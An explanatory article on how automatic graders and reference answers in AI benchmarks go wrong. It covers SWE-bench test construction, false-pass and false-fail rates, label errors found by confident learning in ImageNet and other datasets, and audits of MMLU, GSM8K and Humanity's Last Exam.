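# Errors in the reference answers and test suites that grade AI task success

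## How an automatic grader decides that a task was solved

AI developers and researchers measure what a system can do by counting how many tasks it completes in a fixed collection called a benchmark. People don't read most of the results. Instead, a program called the grader compares each result with material prepared in advance by the benchmark's creators and returns a pass or a fail. That material can be wrong, and the comparison can be too strict or too loose, so correct work sometimes fails and incorrect work sometimes passes. Since about 2021, researchers have checked image-recognition test sets, exam questions for language models and programming tasks for such errors. Some audits found that scores had understated models' abilities, and others found that scores had overstated them. The scores also matter outside research. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how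 the company used a coding benchmark to track whether its models could act on their own, which is one of the risk categories in its safety rules.

### Three ways of grading

The simplest graders compare an answer with a stored reference answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for AI assistants, each with a single short answer. One question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, according to a US government website; the reference answer is 90. The grader normalises both answers according to their type (number, words or list) and then requires them to be identical. Because this leaves little room for variation, the prompt also includes formatting rules: no commas in numbers, no units unless the question calls for them, and no abbreviations.

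A looser version searches the response for the reference answer and ignores the rest. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such a grader needs protection against negation, since "not 90" contains "90", and against responses that list every possible answer.

Code needs a different method, because two programs can both be right without sharing a line. The grader runs the program on chosen inputs and checks how it behaves. Each check is a test, and the program passes if all its tests pass.

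Other tasks end with a change to an environment, such as a cancelled order or a booked flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent (an AI system that acts over several steps with software tools) in customer service for an online shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent can change the company's database only through a fixed set of commands. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one the right commands would have produced. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the strings 54.04 and 41.64.

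This works only if the task has exactly one right end state, so Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the customers' instructions between trial runs until they saw no ambiguity left. They also conceded that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent that issues the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the same state as one that asks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same kind of grading, adds that comparing end states doesn't measure how efficient the agent's steps were or how good the conversation was.

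### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

Much of the auditing has concerned SWE-bench and its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature). A developer had responded to the issue with a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the project had accepted it. The pull request also had to change the project's test files.

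Each pull request was then split in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and the remaining changes became the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the pull request, but not the tests or the reference solution.

To find out which tests are informative, Jimenez and colleagues added the test patch to the old code and ran the tests twice, first without the gold patch and then with it. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the first run and pass on the second, and they are used to check whether a change resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and are used to check that a change doesn't break functions that already worked. They discarded every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or did not install and run properly, which helped reduce some 93,000 pull requests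 to the final 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Grading repeats the procedure with the model's patch in place of the gold patch:

1. The grader restores the old code and installs it.
2. It applies the test patch and then the model's patch, with one attempt at automatic repair if the model's patch does not fit.
3. It runs the tests and reads the log.

A task is resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same rule for benchmarks of this type.

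One of the filters addresses a problem that later audits kept finding. A test can fail on the old code only because it calls a function that the reference solution adds, under a name that the developer chose and a model cannot work out from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues therefore removed candidates whose first log contained either of two Python errors typical of missing names. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automatic pipeline for building such tasks, uses the term "error2pass" for the wider pattern in which a test cannot run before the reference solution is applied. The paper warns that these tasks can make models look weaker than they are.

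According to OpenAI, an edit that passes the fail-to-pass tests has solved the issue, and one that passes the pass-to-pass tests has broken nothing unrelated. The validation runs establish only that the unchanged code fails and that one particular solution passes. The process doesn't include running a second correct solution, which might expose tests that are too strict, or a plausible wrong one, which might expose tests that are too loose.

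### False passes and false fails

A grader can go wrong in two directions. The table shows both, with invented counts for 1,000 results, 600 of them correct.

| | Grader marks a pass | Grader marks a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result is correct** | true pass: 570 | false fail: 30 | 600 |
| **Result is incorrect** | false pass: 80 | true fail: 320 | 400 |
| **Total** | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

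The false-fail rate is the share of correct results that the grader marks as incorrect, here 30 of 600, or 5%. The false-pass rate is the share of incorrect results that it marks as correct, here 80 of 400, or 20%. Many papers call a false fail a "false negative" and a false pass a "false positive".

The false-pass rate differs from the share of passes that are incorrect, which in the table is 80 of 650, or 12%. That share depends on the model as well as the grader. Suppose a weaker model gets only 100 of the 1,000 right, and the grader's two error rates stay the same. The grader then passes 95 correct results and 180 incorrect ones. The false-pass rate is still 20%, but 65% of the passes are incorrect.

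Audits report either the share of passing solutions that are wrong or the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that pass. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compared patches by the model Claude Opus 4.8 with formal specifications, mathematical statements of what the code must do. Of 421 patches that had passed the ordinary tests, 122 (29%) violated the specification. The false-pass rate must be much higher. The run covered 500 tasks, so 79 patches had failed the tests. Even if all 79 were incorrect, the tests had passed 122 of 201 incorrect patches, or 61%. If some of the 79 were correct, the rate is higher still. The audit examined only patches that had passed, so it could lower the model's score but not raise it.

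*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of graders used to reward models during training, calculates a grader's error rate as the share of incorrect results it passes. In mathematics, a grader that took the first number in a response as the answer passed 100 of 120 incorrect responses. Requiring an explicit marker before the final answer cut that to 28, and further tightening cut it to none. This rate depends on which incorrect results are included in the set, and it does not measure how often a real model makes those mistakes.

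A grader can also make few errors of one kind and many of the other. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined test suites written by language models and found that the solutions they accepted were almost always correct, but that they accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions. Checking only the accepted solutions would have missed this problem. The paper's remedy was to discard every suite that rejected a solution already known to be correct. In one set of problems, this reduced the false-fail rate from 58–92% to at most 5%, though it left fewer suites.

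Some audits count defects in the grader but give no rate. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on using coding agents to revive old software, lists 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which caused false fails and 2 false passes. In all but one case, the authors had first blamed the model. Because one defect may make a single grade wrong or hundreds, such a count is a poor guide to how far a score is off.

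### Five sources of error

A coding task might read, "Write a function `median` that returns the median of a list of numbers." Hidden tests call the function on a few lists and compare its output with stored values.

The stored value may be wrong. Suppose a reference solution for finding the median sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. This is a mistake for lists of even length, where the median is the mean of the two middle elements. For the list 1, 3, 4, 10, the solution returns 4, but the median is 3.5. If a test stores 4 as the expected answer, it fails every correct function and passes any function with the same mistake. Running the reference solution against the test will not reveal the error, because its output matches the stored value.

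When several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, that is a good reason to recheck the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports a case in which four candidate solutions agreed on an area that differed from the stored one, and the stored one was right. The program that generated the stored area had first repaired a polygon whose sides crossed, and the grading code had not.

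The task may be underspecified. Suppose the task text doesn't specify what `median` should do with an empty list. One programmer returns nothing, another raises an error, and both have followed the text. If a hidden test accepts only the error, the other solution fails because of a requirement its author couldn't have known. However, a gap in the text doesn't always make a task underspecified, because the surrounding code may fill it. If every neighbouring function in the same file raises an error on an empty list, a careful programmer would do the same. For this reason, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later coding benchmark, gave its AI reviewers access to the surrounding code, where they could often find what the task text had left out.

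An overly strict test requires an implementation detail that the task text never mentions. For example, if the reference solution uses a helper function called `middle_pair` and a test calls that helper directly, a correct `median` without the helper fails. The fix is to loosen the test, whereas the empty-list problem needs another sentence in the task text. (In an earlier audit, OpenAI called overly strict tests "narrow" and tests of behaviour that the text omits "wide".) The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Human reviewers often gave a task several labels, and their judgments overlapped with the AI reviewers' categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI also has a separate category for misleading text, such as a task that specifies the lower of the two middle values when the tests check for their mean.

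A test suite with low coverage can accept incomplete solutions. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the only test checks that the list 1, 2, 3 returns 2. A function that picks the middle element without sorting would pass, and so would a function that always returns 2.

Finally, the environment (the software and settings under which the tests run) may be broken. In Python 2, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3. A function that correctly averages 3 and 4 in Python 3 therefore returns 3 in Python 2 and fails a test that expects 3.5. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) names the Python version and the operating system as causes of such failures in the original SWE-bench. A broken environment can also produce false passes. If the grader does not clear the disk between runs, the tests may load a correct `median`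 left over from an earlier run and pass an empty submission.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues state two conditions that a benchmark must meet for its scores to mean what they appear to mean. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity requires that the agent receives a positive grade if and only if it did the task, so a grader violates this condition by failing correct work as well as by passing incorrect work.

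Outcome validity requires the false-pass and false-fail cells of the two-by-two table to be empty. Task validity can fail even when they are. Suppose a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can devise the algorithm for a median. If the model imports the median function from Python's standard library, its answer is correct and the grader rightly passes it. The grade is accurate but doesn't measure whether the model can devise the algorithm. Or suppose a fault prevents the agent from saving files. Even a capable agent then delivers nothing, and the grader rightly fails it.

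An underspecified task violates either outcome validity or task validity, depending on what defines the task. If the text defines it, the empty-list test rejects a correct result, so outcome validity fails. If the hidden tests define it, the result was incorrect, but the agent could not have worked out what the tests required, however well it programmed, so task validity fails. Other problems are also sorted somewhat by convention. Zhu and colleagues put the check for correct reference answers under task validity, although a wrong reference answer shows up in the table as misgraded results. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

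## Wrong labels in the test sets of image, text and audio benchmarks

In a classification benchmark, the reference answer is a label, such as "pier" or "tick" for a photograph, and the model has to pick the same label from a fixed list. Some researchers had found fault with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, before anyone systematically counted label errors across benchmarks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), for example, introduced a new set of labels for its validation images, known as ReaL. The systematic counting began with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which applied one method to ten datasets of images, text and sound. The largest holds 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so a classifier picked out the suspicious labels and people reviewed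 only those.

### How confident learning picks out suspect labels

The method, confident learning, comes from the paper *Confident Learning* (2019). It looks for items on which a trained classifier disagrees with the stored label, and it has four steps.

1. **Predict.** The classifier assigns every item a probability for each class. These probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier has not trained on the item in question, since it might otherwise have memorised a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues usually trained a classifier on the training set, divided the test set into parts, and predicted each part after further training on the others. For ImageNet they started from a published ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.
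2. **Count.** Each class gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the classifier gives to the class on items carrying its label. An item labelled *i* counts as "probably *j*" if its probability for *j* reaches the threshold for *j*. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only towards the most probable class.
3. **Scale.** The counts form a table with given labels as rows and estimated true labels as columns. Scaling each row to the number of items with that label, and then dividing by the size of the dataset, gives the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels. The diagonal holds the items whose label is right, so the error fraction is one minus the sum of the diagonal.
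4. **Rank.** An item's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. If the error fraction is ρ and the dataset has *n* items, the method flags the ρ × *n* items with the lowest margins.

In an invented example, 100 images are labelled "cat" and 100 "dog", with thresholds of 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 counts as probably a dog. One with a dog probability of 0.4 reaches neither threshold and isn't counted. Of the "cat" images, 72 count as cats and 8 as dogs. Of the "dog" images, 76 count as dogs and 4 as cats. Scaling the counts up to 100 images per label gives 90 cats and 10 dogs among the "cat" images, and 95 dogs and 5 cats among the "dog" images. An estimated 15 of the 200 labels, or 7.5%, are therefore wrong, and the method flags the 15 images with the lowest margins.

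The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of a mislabel depends on the true class and not on the individual image. A tiger image is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but every tiger image is assumed to have the same chance of being labelled "cheetah". The "true" labels in the table are only the classifier's estimates, which Northcutt and colleagues used to decide which images people should check.

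### What people found among the flagged items

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared each flagged item with examples of the given class and of the classifier's preferred alternative. Each worker chose one class, the other, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged items to check them all, so the workers checked random samples of 2,500 and 1,000 respectively. The checks cost $1,623 in total.

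| Dataset | Content | Items flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photos, 256 classes | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
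| QuickDraw | doodles | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The ten error rates average 3.3%, and the ten confirmation rates average 51%. Both averages give tiny MNIST the same weight as QuickDraw. (Error rates in exams for language models are a separate matter, with different causes.)

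"Error" also covers different things. In the text datasets, the label of a newsgroup post is the group it appeared in, and the label of a film review comes from the score its writer gave, so nobody had read the texts to label them. A reviewer who gives a high score but mostly complains has not made a mistake, and a model that reads the review as negative has not clearly made one either.

Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues call 1,428 correctable because a majority of reviewers preferred the classifier's alternative label. In 597 cases a majority saw both classes, in 293 a majority saw neither, and in 598 there was no majority. An image that shows the labelled object together with another one therefore counts as an error, and such images make up about a fifth of the total.

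### Why 5.83% is a floor for ImageNet

The crowd workers saw only the images that the classifier had flagged, 11% of the set. To look for label errors it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, with at most one of each kind per class. The "experts" were the three authors and an experienced data labeller, who did not know which images had been flagged. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds, and discussed the 23% on which they initially disagreed.

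They found problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Errors are thus 2.6 times as common among flagged images, but most lie outside the flagged set because it is so small. Unflagged images make up 89% of the total, so a 16% error rate among them amounts to about 14% of all images. Adding the 6% already confirmed gives a total near 20%.

Images that contain the labelled object along with another account for 9.1 of the 16 percentage points. If a label counts as wrong only when the labelled object is missing from the image, the review found 69 errors among the 1,000 unflagged images and 264 among the 934 flagged ones, which works out at about 9% of ImageNet.

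Later relabelling supports a figure somewhat above that. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators drew a box around every immediately visible object from the 1,000 classes in all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels named something that wasn't in the image, including the 3.8% of images that contained no ImageNet object. A third of the images had more than one valid label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong based on the same annotations, excluding images the annotators were unsure about, and 15.7% based on ReaL. The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, so part of the remaining uncertainty is about what the pictures show.

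Error rates also vary widely between classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier check in which ecologists helped review 13,450 ImageNet pictures, mostly of wild animals. The error rate was 12% overall and more than 90% in some classes.

Confident learning has missed most errors elsewhere too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a review of a scanned-document benchmark, which took seven annotators about two years. The method estimated an error rate of 2.0–6.0%, whereas the reviewers found a wrong or unsure label on 11.8% of pages. It found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels. One weakness is that the classifier learns from the labels under audit, so it also learns any mistake that is common enough. The totals are closer on CIFAR-10, where Guo reports that 0.8% of labels differ from the most common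 answer among some 50 people, compared with 0.54% in the audit. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identifies there do not correspond well to the ones people recognise.

AudioSet's 1.35% is probably the least informative number in the table. A clip can carry several labels, so a label can be missing as well as wrong. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) cites an estimated label error above 50% for 30% of AudioSet's classes. Even the quality estimate by AudioSet's creators leaves out missing labels, according to *PSLA* (2021), because they only checked that the labeled sound was present in ten clips from each class. For example, some clips are labeled "Male Speech", "Female Speech" or "Child Speech" but not "Speech". The creators of a similar dataset, *FSD50K* (2020), measured both kinds of error in 11,847 clips. Annotators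 rejected 5.7% of the labels, but 50.9% of the clips lacked at least one correct label.

### What the errors do to rankings

Northcutt and colleagues compared the rankings of 34 published ImageNet classifiers before and after label correction. They relabeled 1,428 images and dropped another 1,488 whose labels were confirmed wrong but for which the workers had not agreed on a single replacement. Across the whole corrected set, the rankings hardly changed.

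On the 1,428 mislabelled images alone, NASNet, a large network, ranked 1st of 34 models with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to 1st. Because the original labels of these images are wrong, an answer that matches one is a false pass, and an answer that matches the corrected label is a false fail. NASNet had false passes on 19.6% of the images and false fails on 66.3%, compared with 6.5% and 82.4% for ResNet-18.

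The two findings are compatible because the mislabelled images make up only 2.9% of the corrected set. ResNet-18's 16-point lead over NASNet on them amounts to about half a point of overall accuracy, far too little to close the gap between a strong and a weak model. Rankings can change little even when a much larger share of the labels is wrong. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. In that part, 32% of the images have no correct label among the accepted answers. With corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

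Northcutt and colleagues read the reversal as evidence that larger models learn and reproduce the systematic mistakes in the labels. They say this may be because small models lack the capacity to fit the pattern of errors, or because researchers chose the designs of newer, larger models partly for their scores on these labels. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) adopts the capacity explanation.

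Real-world data may contain more mislabelled items than a curated benchmark, so Northcutt and colleagues asked how common they would have to be before ResNet-18 became the better choice. They removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share *N* of originally mislabelled ones, and kept scoring with corrected labels. A model's accuracy is then

*N* × (accuracy on the mislabelled images) + (1 − *N*) × (accuracy on the rest).

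ResNet-50 is ahead of ResNet-18 at the starting point of 2.9%, but according to the paper, ResNet-18 overtakes it at about 9%. On the original labels, the more powerful models stay ahead throughout, so someone relying on those labels would pick the wrong model.

But the 9% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images. With *N* at 9%, the formula gives a tie only if ResNet-50 leads by about 0.9 points on everything else. The standard versions of these networks score roughly 70% and 76% on ImageNet, and a six-point lead would put the tie near 40%. The order certainly flips at some noise level, but someone should recompute that level before anyone relies on the claim that a slight increase is enough.

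### Did the flagging model favour its relatives?

Another reason for caution about the reversal is an inference from the audit's method and its table of individual model scores, not a published criticism.

The workers saw only ImageNet images whose original label had been given a low probability by a ResNet-50. The "corrected" label was the class this network rated most probable, once at least three workers had agreed with it. If the network were included in the ranking, it would match almost none of the original labels and almost all of the corrected ones, so correcting the labels would move it from last place to first, regardless of its size. Any model that makes similar predictions would get some of the same advantage.

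Guo's results include a clear example of half of this effect. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model, CLIP ViT-L/14, could not classify. That model ranks last of the 103 on the part Guo rescored, below even the 2012 network AlexNet, and correcting the labels moves it up only two places.

Several details in the audit's table fit this account better than an effect of size:

- ResNet-18 has exactly the profile of a flagging model, and it stands alone. It matches 82% of the corrected labels, the runner-up 74%, and the next 18 models are all within about five points of the runner-up.
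- The runner-up is a ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place. This is the version from the software library PyTorch. The version from another library, Keras, ranks 28th, although it has the same architecture. Of the seven architectures listed in both libraries, six rank higher in their PyTorch version, by 7 to 26 places. NASNet, the model with the famous fall, comes from Keras.
- AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network, are near the bottom on both counts. In one family of plain PyTorch networks, accuracy on the corrected labels rises with size, from 70.4% for VGG-11 to 72.3% for VGG-19.

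None of this proves that selection produced the reversal. The PyTorch ResNet-50 in the ranking can't be the network that did the flagging, or it would match far more than 74% of the corrected labels. The audit describes further training on the test images, which may account for the difference. The Keras result shows that sharing an architecture with the flagging model is not enough to do well. Crowd workers also had to agree with each correction, so most of the new labels should be right. But they may have accepted slightly too many. On the flagged images that both groups judged, crowd workers accepted the network's alternative in 25% of cases and expert reviewers in 18%. The crowd workers accepted a change from "tick" to "scorpion" for a picture of a camel spider, so both labels are wrong.

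The audit repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where the small VGG-11 came first on corrected labels and the larger VGG-19 came 11th of 13. That comparison used 18 images. VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7. The model that flagged the images was also a VGG, so the replication has the same problem.

The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues is a better test, because annotators went through every image, not a selection made with a ResNet-50. On single-label images whose original label was wrong, the ranking of ten models is again nearly the reverse of their ranking on correctly labelled images. EVA-02, the best of the ten on correctly labelled images, ranks last with 35.6% right, while GPT-5.4, one of the weakest on correctly labelled images, ranks first with 46.1%. So some reversal remains without the suspect selection step. But GPT-5.4 is not a small model, and the results divide instead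 between classifiers built on ImageNet's own labels, which score 36–37%, and general models that learned from other material, which score 43–46%. The three classifiers trained directly on ImageNet labels are within 1.2 points of one another. Volkov and colleagues also showed their annotators suggestions from OpenCLIP, an image-and-text model, and later from multimodal language models, which could have biased the new labels in favour of models of those kinds.

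There is fairly good evidence that training on ImageNet's labels teaches a model some of their mistakes, but much weaker evidence that small models are the safer choice for noisy data. Rescoring the original 34 classifiers on the full set of new labels would test the two claims separately. Ideally, the annotators who provided those labels would not have seen any model's suggestions.

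## Wrong and ambiguous reference answers in exams for language models

Developers also test language models with exams like those for students, made up of multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Errors can occur in the reference answers, which together form the answer key, or in the questions. A question may leave out a figure, contradict itself or have two right answers, and an expert may need hours to notice. Auditors can rarely check every question that closely, so the error rates they report depend on how they picked questions and what they counted as an error.

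### MMLU and its re-annotation

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question and about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, with little documentation. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had 14 experts check all 5,700. The result is known as MMLU-Redux. Where possible, the experts traced a question to its original source. They looked for five faults, starting with the wording and ending with the key:

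1. The question is unclear, for example because it refers to an earlier question that is missing.
2. The options are unclear, for example because one option has been split into two.
3. No option is correct.
4. More than one option is correct.
5. One option is correct, but the key names another.

More than 9% of the sampled questions had one of these faults. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, so Gema and colleagues used stratified sampling to estimate the rate for the whole exam at 6.49%. They also had three annotators review five error-prone subjects and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had an error ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

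Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its questions. The key was wrong in about 30%, often on simple matters such as what a pandemic is, which suggests that something went wrong when the answers were copied from the textbook. Logical fallacies and college chemistry had error rates above 20%. Some chemistry questions originally ran over several lines, and part of the text became option A while option D was lost. The formal logic key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two are equivalent. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. Law questions assume US law but don't specify it.

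In virology, the worst-affected subject, removing the faulty questions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 60% to 91% and the largest Llama 3.1 model's from 57% to 93%. Gema and colleagues emphasise the changes in rank, such as Llama's rise from 16th to first. But Llama was 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models, and it came first in a comparison of only ten, tied with three others. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right, so the differences in score are very weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

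GPT-4's reported score in human sexuality falls from 91% to 43% when only sound questions count. Faulty questions can't explain this drop, because at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, and the subject isn't on the paper's list of those with error rates above 10%. A difference in how the two runs extracted the model's answers seems more likely.

In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key during training, since correct reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer. This suspicion is reasonable for questions with a wrong key, but weaker for unclear questions, where a model can still guess the expected answer. For example, a model that assumes US law will often match a key that also assumes it.

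Gema and colleagues also looked into having language models find the errors. They considered instructing a model to sort questions into "ok" and "not ok", giving it two examples of each error type, asking it to reason step by step, supplying passages retrieved from other documents, and training it further for the task. They concluded that repairing MMLU automatically was hard, even with the experts' error types to work from. Repair also requires correcting the errors once they are found, but at the time of the paper MMLU-Redux only marked the faulty questions and did not replace the stored answers.

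### Platinum benchmarks

When models score 90–95% on a benchmark, developers tend to treat it as finished and blame the remaining failures on errors in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether that is true by cleaning fifteen such benchmarks, using random subsets of most of them, until a score of 100% should be possible. They call the results platinum benchmarks.

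Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models, whereas confident learning relies on one classifier. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. They corrected wrong answers to sound questions and removed badly written questions, which often had no simple fix. One badly written problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

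| Benchmark subset | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| Three simpler arithmetic sets | 442 | 21 | 3 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Three logic sets | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Three reading-comprehension sets | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
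| VQA v2.0 (questions about images) | 600 | 352 | all revised |

In total, 662 of 3,662 questions were removed, more than half of them from VQA v2.0. The reading comprehension sets did badly because many of their questions are so open-ended that nobody can list every acceptable answer. One of these three sets also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, some of which are nonsense. For example, a worker turned an ordinary question into "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

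The paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but 27 faulty questions out of 300 is 9%. The higher figure is closer to the rate in later work using the same group's annotations, in which 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) are marked invalid. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody inspects a question unless a model fails it. A fault goes unnoticed if every model reads an ambiguous question as its author did or gives the same wrong answer as the key.

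The leading models of the time scored about 95% on GSM8K, so there were more faulty questions than failures. Some of the failures may still have been the models' own mistakes, because a model can match the key on a faulty question, for example by guessing what the author meant. At 95%, a model fails 15 of 300 questions. With 27 faulty questions in the set, it must have matched the key on at least 12 of them.

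In most of the fifteen cases, Vendrow and colleagues attribute more than half of the models' failures to errors in the benchmark. On most of the cleaned sets, though, every model still failed at least one question. Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", which asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. This systematic weakness was among the failures that developers had dismissed as noise.

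### Why 5% matters more near the top

Suppose an exam has 10,000 questions and 5% of them have a wrong reference answer. For simplicity, suppose a model is equally accurate on all questions and never matches a wrong reference answer by accident. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the grader marks 300 of its 6,000 correct answers as wrong.

| True accuracy | Score | Failures recorded | Failures caused by the key | Share of failures |
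|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 4,300 | 300 | 7% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 975 | 475 | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 595 | 495 | 83% |

A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores three points too low, and most of its recorded failures are real mistakes. At 95%, half of the recorded failures come from errors in the answer key. The last two rows show how this distorts comparisons. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes as the stronger one, 5% against 1%, but the grader records only 1.6 times as many failures. Anyone using these scores to choose a model for work where mistakes have serious consequences would badly underestimate the difference.

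The top models' scores are also close enough that a few faulty questions can reverse their order. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original GSM8K and second on the revised version.

A model that has memorised the key also passes the faulty questions, so it can score above 95%. Under the simplifying assumption about accidental matches, a solver who answered every question correctly without seeing the key could not. A very high score on an exam with known errors is therefore a reason to check for contamination.

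### Humanity's Last Exam

Grade-school mathematics is easy to check, but only a handful of people may be able to tell whether the reference answer to an expert question is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and people with graduate degrees. A prize pool of $500,000 and the offer of co-authorship attracted submissions. The exam's makers reviewed a question only if leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, if at most one model got it right.

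That filter raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 500 of which have a wrong key, and the models can answer 85% of the others. The filter removes 8,075 sound questions and keeps 1,425. It keeps all 500 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key. The error rate rises from 5% to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they make the filter about as strict as the real one, which let through roughly 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 logged attempts.

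Catching the errors was then left to human reviewers, but their instructions didn't require them to do so. They were asked to check whether the answer made sense, but could skip this if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Their ratings mostly concerned difficulty and clarity. The grader can't catch the errors either, because it is a language model that compares each response with the key and is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

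In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature agent, Crow, and independent experts. It counted an answer as wrong if peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted it. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, around 30% of the answers were wrong by this standard, the literature supported around 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions in response.

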